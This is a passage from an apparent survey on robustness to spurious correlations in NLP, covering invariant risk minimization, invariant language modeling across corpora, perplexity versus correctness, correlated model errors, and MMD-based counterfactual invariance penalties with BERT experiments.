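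Average OOD accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM, and all ten pairs improved. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), where the text contains more cues other than gender. The gain also varied a lot between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2.

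The last experiment used names that already carry associations from pretraining. In 5% of a set of film reviews, an actor's name was replaced with Morgan Freeman's, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler's, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment in all of the altered reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. The test set contained each review without an inserted name, with a matching name and with a misleading one, and overall OOD accuracy is calculated across all three versions.

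| λ | Overall OOD accuracy | Accuracy lost to a misleading name, negative reviews | Same, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 73.9% | 22.1 points | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A weak penalty reduced reliance on the names without lowering overall accuracy. At λ = 100, the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Accuracy on negative reviews still dropped by 14.8 points. The average was lower only because positive reviews became *easier* to classify when they mentioned Adam Sandler, which means the model had started to treat his name as a sign of a positive review instead of a negative one. When the names appeared in 25% of reviews, a stronger penalty of λ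 = 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

### What changes when the whole network trains

Freezing DistilBERT gave both methods the same embeddings and left only one linear layer to train, which made the methods easier to compare. It also avoided a problem that IRM has with larger models. If a network fits every training example confidently, it has almost no error in any environment. Rescaling its scores can't reduce the error much further, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses. Fine-tuned encoders can fit their training data this closely, as Sagawa and colleagues' BERT did on MultiNLI. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that extra capacity may let a model satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust, and they leave fully fine-tuned models to future work.

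Dranker and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT gained 4.3 points with one set of markers and about 6 with another. Fine-tuning may explain these smaller gains, but their sentence pairs also gave the model a stronger genuine signal, and they did not flip any labels in SNLI. Nobody has yet compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders on the same task to separate these explanations.

In both studies, researchers built the environments around a feature they already suspected was spurious. The earlier study used constructed environments in all its experiments, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe it as having used MultiNLI's genres. Anyone working with an ordinary dataset has to find a way to divide it so that the spurious association changes across environments while the genuine one stays the same. A random split changes neither, and splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious associations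 or, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn, destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find.

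## Training a language model to be invariant across corpora

Invariance training can also apply to a language model, which learns to predict the next word or a masked one, so the text supplies its own labels. The environments are corpora, such as news, encyclopedias and film subtitles, and the word predictor should stay the same across them. Most corpora come with a record of their source, so researchers don't have to build environments around a suspected feature. Any robustness might also carry over to classifiers later built on the same encoder.

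In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) adapted IRM to language models. They assume only that some features of a context have the same relation to the missing word in every corpus, so the choice of corpora determines what the model should ignore. They don't propose a causal graph, because it is unclear which variables a graph of language production would contain.

### A game between corpora

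The method continues the training of an existing model such as RoBERTa. The model has an encoder and an output head, the last part of the network, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Training then goes as follows:

1. Copy the pretrained head once for each corpus. All the heads share one encoder.
2. Take a batch of text from the first corpus and hide some of its words. Every head scores the candidates for each gap, and the average of these scores gives the prediction.
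3. Compute the error of this averaged prediction, then update the encoder and the first corpus's head. Leave the other heads alone.
4. Do the same with the next corpus, and keep cycling.

The heads are small compared with the encoder, so they add negligible overhead. The loss has no invariance penalty, so there is no penalty weight λ to choose.

The idea comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which treats each environment as a player in a game. Each player can change only its own head, and does so to lower its own error under the averaged prediction. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its error by changing its head while the others keep theirs fixed.

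At an equilibrium, the averaged head must be the best head for every environment, which is the IRM constraint. Suppose one of n environments would have a lower error with some head w′ than with the average. Changing its head to n·w′ minus the sum of the other heads would make the average equal to w′ and lower that environment's error, so the original heads were not at an equilibrium. The argument requires only that heads can be added and multiplied by any number, as linear heads can.

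In an invented example of a pattern that differs between corpora, the best average weight on a formatting mark is +2 in news and −1 in subtitles, and both heads start at 0. Fitting the news head sets its weight to 4, which makes the average 2. Fitting the subtitles head then sets its weight to −6, which makes the average −1. The next values are 10 and −12. The heads' weights keep growing in magnitude and the average keeps swinging, so there is no equilibrium until the encoder stops passing the mark on.

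Limiting the heads to between −10 and 10 makes them end at 10 and −10 and cancel out. But if the best weights are +2 and +1, the same limit gives 10 and −8, which average to 1, so the pattern keeps the smaller of its two weights. With limited heads, the game removes a pattern whose best weights have opposite signs in different corpora, but only weakens one whose best weights have the same sign in all of them.

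Ahuja and colleagues saw similar swings in practice. No known procedure is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in games of this kind. On coloured images of clothing, their model's training accuracy oscillated between about 88% and 75%. The model relied on colour when accuracy was high, and much less when it was low. They therefore stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. On coloured digits, the game reached 59.9% test accuracy with a fixed representation and 49.1% when the representation was trained too, compared with 10.5% for ordinary training.

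The game may help language models less than the theory suggests. Its equilibria are the solutions of IRM, so it avoids the flaws specific to the IRMv1 penalty but is still open to the objection by Rosenfeld and colleagues that a few environments can't rule out many unstable features. Long passages also tend to reveal which corpus they came from, so a flexible model can identify the corpus and predict accordingly without violating the invariance constraint.

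The training procedure may also differ little from ordinary training. If the heads are linear and training uses plain gradient descent, a step on one head moves the average exactly as a smaller step on a single shared head would. The averaged model then gets the same updates as in ordinary training with equal numbers of batches from each corpus and a lower learning rate for the head. Any other benefit has to come from nonlinear heads or a more elaborate optimizer.

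### Two controlled tests

Peyrard and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on two pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They varied the learning rate and the number of training steps, repeated each setting with five random seeds, and compared the methods setting by setting. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives the correct word. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

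The first test used 6,000 clean Wikipedia articles as one environment and 6,000 other articles with their full HTML code as the second. The test set contained only clean articles, so a model that ignores the HTML should do better than one that has also learned to predict tags. In the paired comparison, the probability that the invariant method had lower perplexity was above 95% for both models. The few exceptions came from runs with fewer than 50 training steps. HTML pages contain more lines, so ordinary training used more HTML than clean text, but the results were similar when the two environments had equal numbers of lines.

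The second test changed one known correlation. Peyrard and colleagues split a set of Wikipedia articles in two, left one part unchanged, and swapped every gendered term in the other, so that *he* became *she* and *king* became *queen*. After training, they masked the gendered terms in test sentences and compared the model's scores for the two terms in each pair. Their measure of bias is 0 if the model gives both terms equal probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one. Before training, the bias was 0.39 for DistilBERT and 0.46 for RoBERTa. Constant probability splits of about 85 to 15 and 88 to 12, respectively, would give these values.

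When the two parts were the same size, both methods reduced the bias and neither did better. When the swapped part was only a quarter the size of the other, the invariant method had the lower bias with a probability above 96%, and did about as well as it had with equal parts. The invariant method also predicted words about as well as ordinary training. In the unequal case, RoBERTa's perplexity was 4.16 with the invariant method and 4.14 with ordinary training, and DistilBERT's was 5.82 with both.

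One would expect this pattern from balanced sampling alone. The invariant method draws as many batches from the small part as from the large one, so the opposite correlations count equally. Ordinary training with the same sampling might have done just as well, and the two methods tied when the parts were the same size, which suggests that the separate heads added little. The HTML result with equal numbers of lines is better evidence for the method, since unequal sampling can't easily explain it.

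The gender test is also artificial, as Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping every gendered term breaks true associations, such as the one between a named person and the right pronoun, along with stereotypes.

### Smaller gains on mixed corpora

The third test is closer to how people would use the method. The Pile is a large collection of text from about 20 sources, including books, code, patents and medical papers. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 3, 9 or 13 of these sources and tested on one left out of this training. The table gives perplexity averaged over training settings.

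| Unseen source | Ordinary training | Invariant training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 5.93 | 5.71 | −3.7% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 3.96 | 3.90 | −1.5% |
| General web pages | 4.44 | 4.42 | −0.5% |
| Patents | 4.19 | 4.14 | −1.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 4.17 | 4.13 | −1.0% |
| Full medical papers | 4.29 | 4.23 | −1.4% |
| GitHub code | 5.93 | 5.84 | −1.5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 4.76 | 4.78 | +0.4% |

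Invariant training did better on seven of the eight sources, but the average improvement was only 1.3%, and not all of the differences were statistically significant. The advantage grew with the number of training sources, as expected from the theory.

Peyrard and colleagues offer an explanation based on a distinction that Nanyang Ye and others drew in 2021. In a correlation shift, the relation between familiar features and the label changes. In a diversity shift, the new data contain features that were absent from the training data. Invariance methods can help with correlation shift, which both controlled tests involved. A new corpus probably involves both kinds of shift, and learning to ignore unstable patterns in news and subtitles won't teach a model the vocabulary of patents.

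In a separate experiment on the heads themselves, Peyrard and colleagues split a collection of emails and a collection of medical abstracts into two halves each, and trained one head per half. The heads drifted apart during training, but those for two halves of the same collection stayed closer together than those for different collections. So the heads do pick up information specific to their corpus, but the distances between them don't show whether averaging the heads cancels it.

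### Likelihood and truth

All of these tests score a model by the probability it gives to real text. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, argues that this is the wrong standard for finding out what is true, because high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen daily, such as someone winning the lottery, and repetition can make a falsehood likely. If a training corpus stated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, repeating the claim would be correct by the likelihood standard for a model trained to match that corpus.

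The lottery example is the weaker of the two. Any one ticket is unlikely to win, but a model given the announcement can assign a high probability to that ticket having won. Repeated falsehoods are a harder problem because the evidence itself is wrong.

Likelihood also mixes accuracy with confidence. In an example from the essay, a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 and has a loss of 0.67. At 0.49 it would be wrong, but its loss would rise only to 0.71. A confident mistake, with a probability of 0.01 on the correct answer, has a loss of 4.6. A model can therefore get more answers right and still have a higher average loss.

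Lopez-Paz cites *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) as evidence that this happens under distribution shift. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of lengths seen in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). But on 128-bit strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

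Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can have low perplexity on a long output and still make errors. Suppose a model can copy a certain string of 1,000 bits perfectly, and someone flips one bit. The model's predictions may barely change, so it copies the original string instead. If it gives the flipped bit a probability of 1% and each of the other bits a probability of nearly 100%, its perplexity is about 1.005, which is almost perfect, although the copy is wrong.

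These results weaken the case for judging invariant language models by perplexity, and a 1.3% drop in perplexity on unseen corpora doesn't necessarily mean more correct predictions. Neither experiment tested an invariance method, so the results don't show that invariance is a better guide.

### Asking one question under several framings

Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance when the model answers, without changing its training, and using prompts in place of environments. Given a question, the model first lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change its answer. It answers once under each, then reads all the answers together and extracts what they have in common. For a set of symptoms, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist, and keep the conclusion that all three reach. If the answers share nothing, it should decline to answer. Developers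 could also fine-tune the model on the shared conclusions.

Self-consistency, an established technique, samples many answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote. The new proposal varies the prompt and compares the reasoning as well as the final answers. Lopez-Paz hopes that this will succeed where IRM struggled, because a label gives little information about how a classifier reached it. A written explanation might show that the model called a bird a waterbird only because of the water in the background. The approach works only if the explanation reflects what the model actually did. Using too many framings can also leave the responses with nothing in common except a platitude.

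The essay is a sketch and reports no experiments on the procedure. It also acknowledges that evidence that IRM works better than ordinary training was limited.

The main objection is that a new framing doesn't change what the model learned. IRM compares data from different sources, but the rheumatologist and the endocrinologist are roles played by the same network, trained on the same data. If the model learned from that data that Berlin is the capital of France, it will probably say so as a geographer, a diplomat or a tour guide. Lopez-Paz agrees that the contexts of a single model "are not independent sources", and recommends using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to address errors found throughout the training corpus. The procedure can still detect answers that depend on the wording of the question.

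Research on repeated sampling suggests that the problem is large. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, sampling each case 50 times. On the science questions, 77% of entries had high self-consistency, and 48% of those were wrong. The samples didn't vary the framing, so some of these errors might have disappeared under the new procedure.

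Using different models helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each judge accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula also applies to two framings of one model. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when the errors are independent, 9.8% when ρ is 0.36, and 16.8% when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 1, both accept the same 20%, so the second framing catches none of the first one's errors.

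Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they compared the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

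Other studies also find that models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one suggested cause, but these correlations are harder to interpret because even good forecasters will be wrong together when an event surprises everyone.

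The optional fine-tuning step could reinforce errors that the model makes under every framing, because those errors would become training data. A fair test of the procedure would compare it with self-consistency at the same number of samples and the same share of unanswered questions, since any method looks more accurate when hard questions are skipped.

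## Penalties chosen to match the causal graph

Training across websites or corpora protects a model only against associations that differ between them. A single dataset can be enough if we already know which property of a text should not matter, such as a film's genre, and the dataset records that property for every text. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss to make a model's predictions statistically independent of the property. The right kind of independence depends on the causal graph, and a penalty meant for a different graph can make the model worse.

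Let X be the text, Y the label, f(X) the model's prediction and Z the property that should not matter. X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. The predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. A model that predicts star ratings fails this requirement if replacing Adam Sandler's name with Hugh Grant's changes its output. Feder and colleagues call such a check an invariance test, and contrast it with a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should flip the label.

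Z differs from an environment label. If Z is a review's sentiment, one training set contains every value of Z, and the predictions don't have to be the same on every website.

### Dividing a text by cause and effect

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to their causal links, without saying which words belong to which part:

- the unaffected part, which Z does not influence
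- the irrelevant part, which Z may influence but which has no causal link to the label
- the mixed part, which has causal links to both

Suppose Y is whether readers find a product review helpful and Z is the review's sentiment. Advice about sizing might belong to the unaffected part, and the choice between "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" might belong to the irrelevant part. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and readers find longer reviews more helpful, the extra detail belongs to the mixed part.

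A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the unaffected part. A predictor trained in the ordinary way also uses the irrelevant part, because that part carries information about Z, and a confounder or selection links Z to the label Y. The association between Y and Z is *purely spurious* if the mixed part adds no information about Y once the unaffected part and Z are known.

### What the data must show

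Nobody observes the same review both with and without a property, so counterfactual invariance can't be confirmed from ordinary data. But Veitch and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition that can be tested on such data.

| Causal graph | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label influences the text | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |
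| Causal, with confounding but no selection | Independent of Z outright |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |

In the anti-causal graph, the unaffected part depends on the label but not on Z. It correlates with Z only because the label does, so the correlation disappears among texts with the same label.

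In the causal graph with confounding, the unaffected part and Z are independent, but comparing texts with the same label would create a correlation between them. Suppose book buyers vote "helpful" more readily than clothes buyers, and book reviews are also more positive. A negative review with many votes is then less likely to be about a book, so its votes are more likely to reflect good writing. Among reviews with many votes, negative ones will therefore tend to be better written, even if sentiment and quality are unrelated overall.

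If votes and sentiment both affect whether a review enters the dataset, this selection makes quality and sentiment correlated in the dataset, because quality affects votes. Comparing reviews with equal votes removes that correlation only if sentiment has no effect on votes through the mixed part, which is why the third case requires a purely spurious association. The theorem provides no condition for causal data with both confounding and selection.

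The two conditions also appear in research on fairness, where Z might be sex or race. Unconditional independence from Z is called demographic parity, and independence from Z given the label is called equalized odds. Under the theorem's assumptions, the causal graph determines which one a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy.

### Predictions that meet one condition and violate the other

Suppose a dataset has 500 reviews of romantic comedies, 350 of them positive, and 500 reviews of horror films, 150 of them positive. The table shows how often two invented classifiers predict "positive".

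| Reviews | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, romantic comedy (350) | 80% | 68% |
| Positive, horror (150) | 80% | 92% |
| Negative, romantic comedy (150) | 20% | 8% |
| Negative, horror (350) | 20% | 32% |
| All romantic comedies (500) | 62% | 50% |
| All horror films (500) | 38% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75.2% |

Classifier A treats reviews with the same rating alike regardless of genre, so it meets the conditional requirement. It violates the marginal requirement, that predictions be independent of genre overall, because it predicts "positive" more often for romantic comedies, which have more positive reviews. Classifier B predicts "positive" equally often for both genres, but to do so it has to use the genre and be stricter with romantic comedies than with horror films.

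Predicting ratings is an anti-causal task, so the conditional requirement is the right one. A perfect classifier would meet it but violate the marginal requirement, because 70% of its predictions would be positive for one genre and 30% for the other. When a binary label is associated with Z, predictions can meet both requirements only if they are unrelated to the label.

### From independence to a training penalty

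To turn a condition into a penalty, Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. Comparing averages would miss some differences, so MMD compares individual values using a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They use the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly it falls. With predictions a from one group and b from the other,

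MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b).

If the groups have the same distribution, values are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) describes the property of the Gaussian kernel that ensures the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

For example, suppose one group has scores of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the within-group averages of the kernel are 1 and 0.64, and the between-group average is 0.73. MMD² is therefore 0.19, which is above zero because the groups differ in spread.

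For a binary Z, the two training losses are:

- marginal: prediction error + λ · MMD(predictions where Z = 0, predictions where Z = 1)
- conditional: prediction error + λ · the sum of the same comparison made separately within each label

Training needs Z for every text, but the trained model takes only the text as input. The MMD is estimated from each training batch, so small groups are a practical problem for the conditional penalty. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024. At the frequencies given earlier for MultiNLI, a batch of that size would contain only about 7 entailment and 10 neutral examples with a negation word.

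Other work adapts the penalty to variables with many values. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), on reward models for chat systems, sorts responses into bins by length and compares every pair of bins. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces CIRCE, a single measure of conditional independence that avoids a separate comparison for each value of the label.

### Tests with BERT

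Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at a range of strengths. They first tested an artificial property, Z, in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They set Z for each review by coin flip and used it to choose a suffix for very common words, so that *the* became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". (The altered words are *the* and *a* in the main text but *and* and *the* in the appendix.) The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then sampled the reviews so that Z matched the label only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training.

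Swapping the suffixes in a test review gives its exact counterfactual. With the conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal task, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. With the marginal penalty, the lowest share was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could make the predicted probabilities stable too, but accuracy was then very low. This would be expected if the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to ignore the label.

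The next tests used sentiment as Z, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. In the causal task, the label was whether a review had many helpful votes. In the anti-causal task, it was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" (many boots, for example, don't). To measure sensitivity to Z, the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions more stable in both tasks. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them less stable than ordinary training did. This may be because, as with Classifier B, equal totals for the two values of Z can require a model to rely more on Z.

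These counterfactuals are rougher than the suffix swaps because changing the adjectives leaves other signs of sentiment in place. A model could therefore pass the test and still rely on sentiment.

The same two tasks tested robustness to distribution shift. In training, the label matched sentiment in 30% of reviews, and the test sets varied this share. A rule that guesses the opposite of the sentiment would be right 70% of the time in training, but only 20% if the share rose to 80%. Ordinary BERT clearly relied on sentiment. Its accuracy fell steeply as the share rose, and in the causal task it was worse than chance at 80%. Models with a low value of the matching MMD did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set. A user could measure that MMD on held-out training data, which gives some guidance for choosing λ without OOD examples.

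On MultiNLI, Z was the presence of a negation word. The task is anti-causal because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

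All three sets of tests support matching the penalty to the graph. However, the test conditions favoured this approach, because the researchers knew what Z was, had its value for every text, and mostly shifted only its association with the label.

### What the guarantee covers

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error has the lowest error of any invariant predictor on new data, provided the causal relations and overall label frequencies stay the same and only the confounding or selection that links Y to Z changes. This holds for any anti-causal task. For causal tasks, the association must be purely spurious, and under confounding the text and the confounder must also have additive effects on the label. Otherwise the relation between text and label could change with the confounder.

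The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor in the worst case. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and reviewers write *terrifying* exactly when they liked a horror film. The word depends on both opinion and genre, so an invariant predictor can't use it. If the text contains no other information about the rating, that predictor gives every review a 50% chance of being positive. A rule that predicts 100% when *terrifying* appears and 50% otherwise is never worse, however the association between genre and rating changes, and is better whenever the word occurs. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is the best worst-case choice if the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

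A more basic limit is that independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Suppose a classifier calls half of the reviews positive in each of two genres. Changing the genre might alter no predictions, or it might alter all of them, half from positive to negative and half the other way. Both cases look the same in ordinary data. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how many predictions could change.

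The frequency of a prediction can provide such a limit, though. In their simplest example, where Z is the only influence apart from random noise, their formula implies that if a classifier flags 10% of texts for each value of Z, changing Z can alter at most 20% of its predictions. This limit is somewhat reassuring for rare labels such as toxicity.

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions on the graph under which independence *is* sufficient for counterfactual invariance. It uses a weaker definition of invariance, which compares the distribution of predictions across groups of cases. Depending on how finely it divides the cases, this definition can accept a classifier whose individual predictions change, as long as the changes balance out.

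Fawkes and Evans also prove that if all the variables are discrete and Z influences every one of them, then in almost all causal models only a constant predictor is invariant. This result does not apply to the suffix test, because the coin flip did not influence most words in a review. It is more worrying for sentiment, which may influence nearly every word a reviewer chooses. But real language is not a randomly chosen causal model, and an approximately invariant predictor may still be useful.

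The penalty has two further practical limits. If Z and the unaffected part of the text share a common cause, they are correlated for legitimate reasons, and the penalty removes more information than necessary. The penalty also works only on a property that someone has measured. Ravuru and Srivastava search for suspect patterns that nobody has annotated, which could supply candidates for Z, but someone still has to decide whether the label depends on them.

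### Features that the label depends on

Joshi and colleagues argue that the label does depend on many of the spurious features studied in language tasks, such as negation. They call these features *necessary*, and they call features like a director's name *irrelevant*.

To estimate a feature's probability of necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in about 20 randomly chosen examples, then relabelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for words shared by premise and hypothesis, and 0 for "!!", an artificial marker they had added to hypotheses. The first two estimates are rough because they rest on so few examples, but both are clearly higher than the marker's.

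The distinction predicts what happens when training data is balanced. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MultiNLI examples with high word overlap, in equal numbers for each label, and tested it on examples with low overlap. They also did the reverse, then repeated the experiment with the marker in place of overlap. Models did about equally well with and without the marker. Models trained on high overlap did poorly on low overlap, especially on entailments, even though overlap had never predicted the label in their training data. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may depend on "the whole week" meaning "the entire week", and a low-overlap example on northern Canada being cold.

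Removing a necessary feature from the embeddings does more damage. The researchers repeatedly trained a linear classifier to detect the feature and removed the direction it relied on. After about 300 rounds, word overlap had become much harder to detect, and accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap had fallen sharply. Removing the "!!" marker had no significant effect on accuracy. With negation, accuracy was much more stable at first and then dropped suddenly, so the evidence for harm is weaker than for overlap.

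They also measured how easily a linear classifier could read each feature from the embeddings after different kinds of training. Higher numbers in the table mean the feature is easier to read.

| Training | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Minimizing worst-group error | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
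| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

The last two methods give less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model can already solve. Two of the four methods made the marker much harder to recover from the embeddings, but none made overlap or negation harder to recover. A model has to represent "not" to understand "not good", so finding a necessary feature like this in the embeddings is not evidence that debiasing has failed.

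This is compatible with the MultiNLI result, where a penalty on negation improved performance on the worst group, because the conditional penalty still lets a model use negation. It only requires predictions to have the same distribution with and without a negation word among examples with the same label. A model that interprets every negation correctly meets this requirement.

The two studies also use different counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues delete *not* from "will not grow" and let the label change. In the anti-causal graph of Veitch and colleagues, Z is the writer's intention to use negation, and changing it does not change the label. A worker who still had to write a contradiction but did not intend to use negation might have written "will shrink" instead. A good model should change its answer when *not* is deleted but give the same answer to both contradictions.

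Eisenstein doubts that any such formal criterion can single out negation as the suspect word. In the simple grammar described earlier, an adjective such as *great* behaves like negation because changing it can reverse the sentiment, yet it can be uninformative on its own. Preferring that models learn sentiment from *great* therefore requires a further argument. One possible argument he raises is that each feature should directly inform only a few tasks, which would count against a general-purpose word such as *not*.

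### Matching an effect instead of removing it

If the label depends partly on a feature, a model could be trained to depend on it to the same degree. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) estimate how much a feature changes the label. They then add copies of the training texts with the feature switched, and give each copy a label consistent with that estimate. Setting the effect to zero gives ordinary invariance training.

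They tested this with BERT on toxicity in online comments, with the word *kill* as the feature, and on IMDb reviews containing a numerical rating such as "8/10". For the ratings, the estimated effect was 53 percentage points, compared with the 72 implied by an ordinarily trained model. Group accuracy below is the average over four combinations of label and feature.

| Method | Comments: overall | Comments: groups | Reviews: overall | Reviews: groups |
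|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Effect set to zero | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Effect set to the estimate | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |

On the comments, matching the estimate did best on both measures, but it beat setting the effect to zero by less than a point. On the reviews, setting the effect to zero gave higher group accuracy than matching the estimate, with almost the same overall accuracy. Deleting the ratings gave much higher group accuracy but lowered overall accuracy by 10 points. Overall accuracy on the reviews is not very informative, because a rule that uses only the rating would score about 90%. With the effect set to the estimate, BERT still classified only 15% of the negative reviews with a high rating correctly. The experiment is weak evidence for matching effects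 when the aim is robustness to a changed association.

### Several properties, or an unknown graph

Real data can have several irrelevant properties, each with its own relation to the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for all these relations. In their method, CACM, the user specifies how each property relates to the label, and CACM applies a matching MMD penalty to each.

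The experiments used only images. In one, the model had to recognize toys under lighting that correlated with the type of toy, and the training environments contained different toys. The causal graph then requires predictions to be independent of lighting among images that share both a label and an environment. A penalty enforcing this gave 85.4% accuracy. Comparing images with the same label gave 79.7%, comparing images from the same environment gave 76.2%, and requiring independence across all images gave 72.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so even the wrong penalties helped at a well-chosen strength. At high strength, accuracy with a wrong penalty fell below 40%. Choosing the strength was easier than it would be in practice, because the validation images came from the test distribution.

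Behnam and Wang try to remove the need for the user to know the graph. Their method uses the environment in place of Z and measures how badly the current representation violates each of three independence conditions: the conditional one, the marginal one, and one that corresponds to the IRM constraint. The penalty is a weighted sum of the three violations V_k, with weights proportional to exp(−βV_k). As β increases during training, the weight shifts to the condition that the representation comes closest to satisfying. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and remain useful, but can satisfy a wrong one only by discarding information about the label.

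On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, the method identified the right graph at least 95% of the time. This result depends on strong assumptions about the possible graphs. Kaur and colleagues show that under their more general graph, observed data aren't enough to distinguish confounding, selection and a direct effect of the label.

The results on coloured digits also do not clearly support matching the penalty to the graph. The method scored 45.2% on reversed colours and ordinary training scored 27.2%, but guessing would give 50%. CIRCE, which applied the correct condition throughout, scored only 10.3%. Behnam and Wang attribute this to the limited training budget shared by all the methods.

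With a frozen pretrained network, their method beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.4 points on three image collections. They chose the penalty's strength using accuracy on the test domain. When they fine-tuned the whole network on one of these collections and tested it on photographs, the advantage disappeared. Their method scored 95.0%, and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

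## Fine-tuning pretrained encoders with causal adjustment

Behnam and Wang's penalty lost its advantage when the whole encoder was fine-tuned, which is how most people use pretrained encoders. An encoder such as BERT represents tone, topic and much else before any training on labelled examples, but fine-tuning on a few thousand reviews can still make it rely on a website's name instead of the praise.

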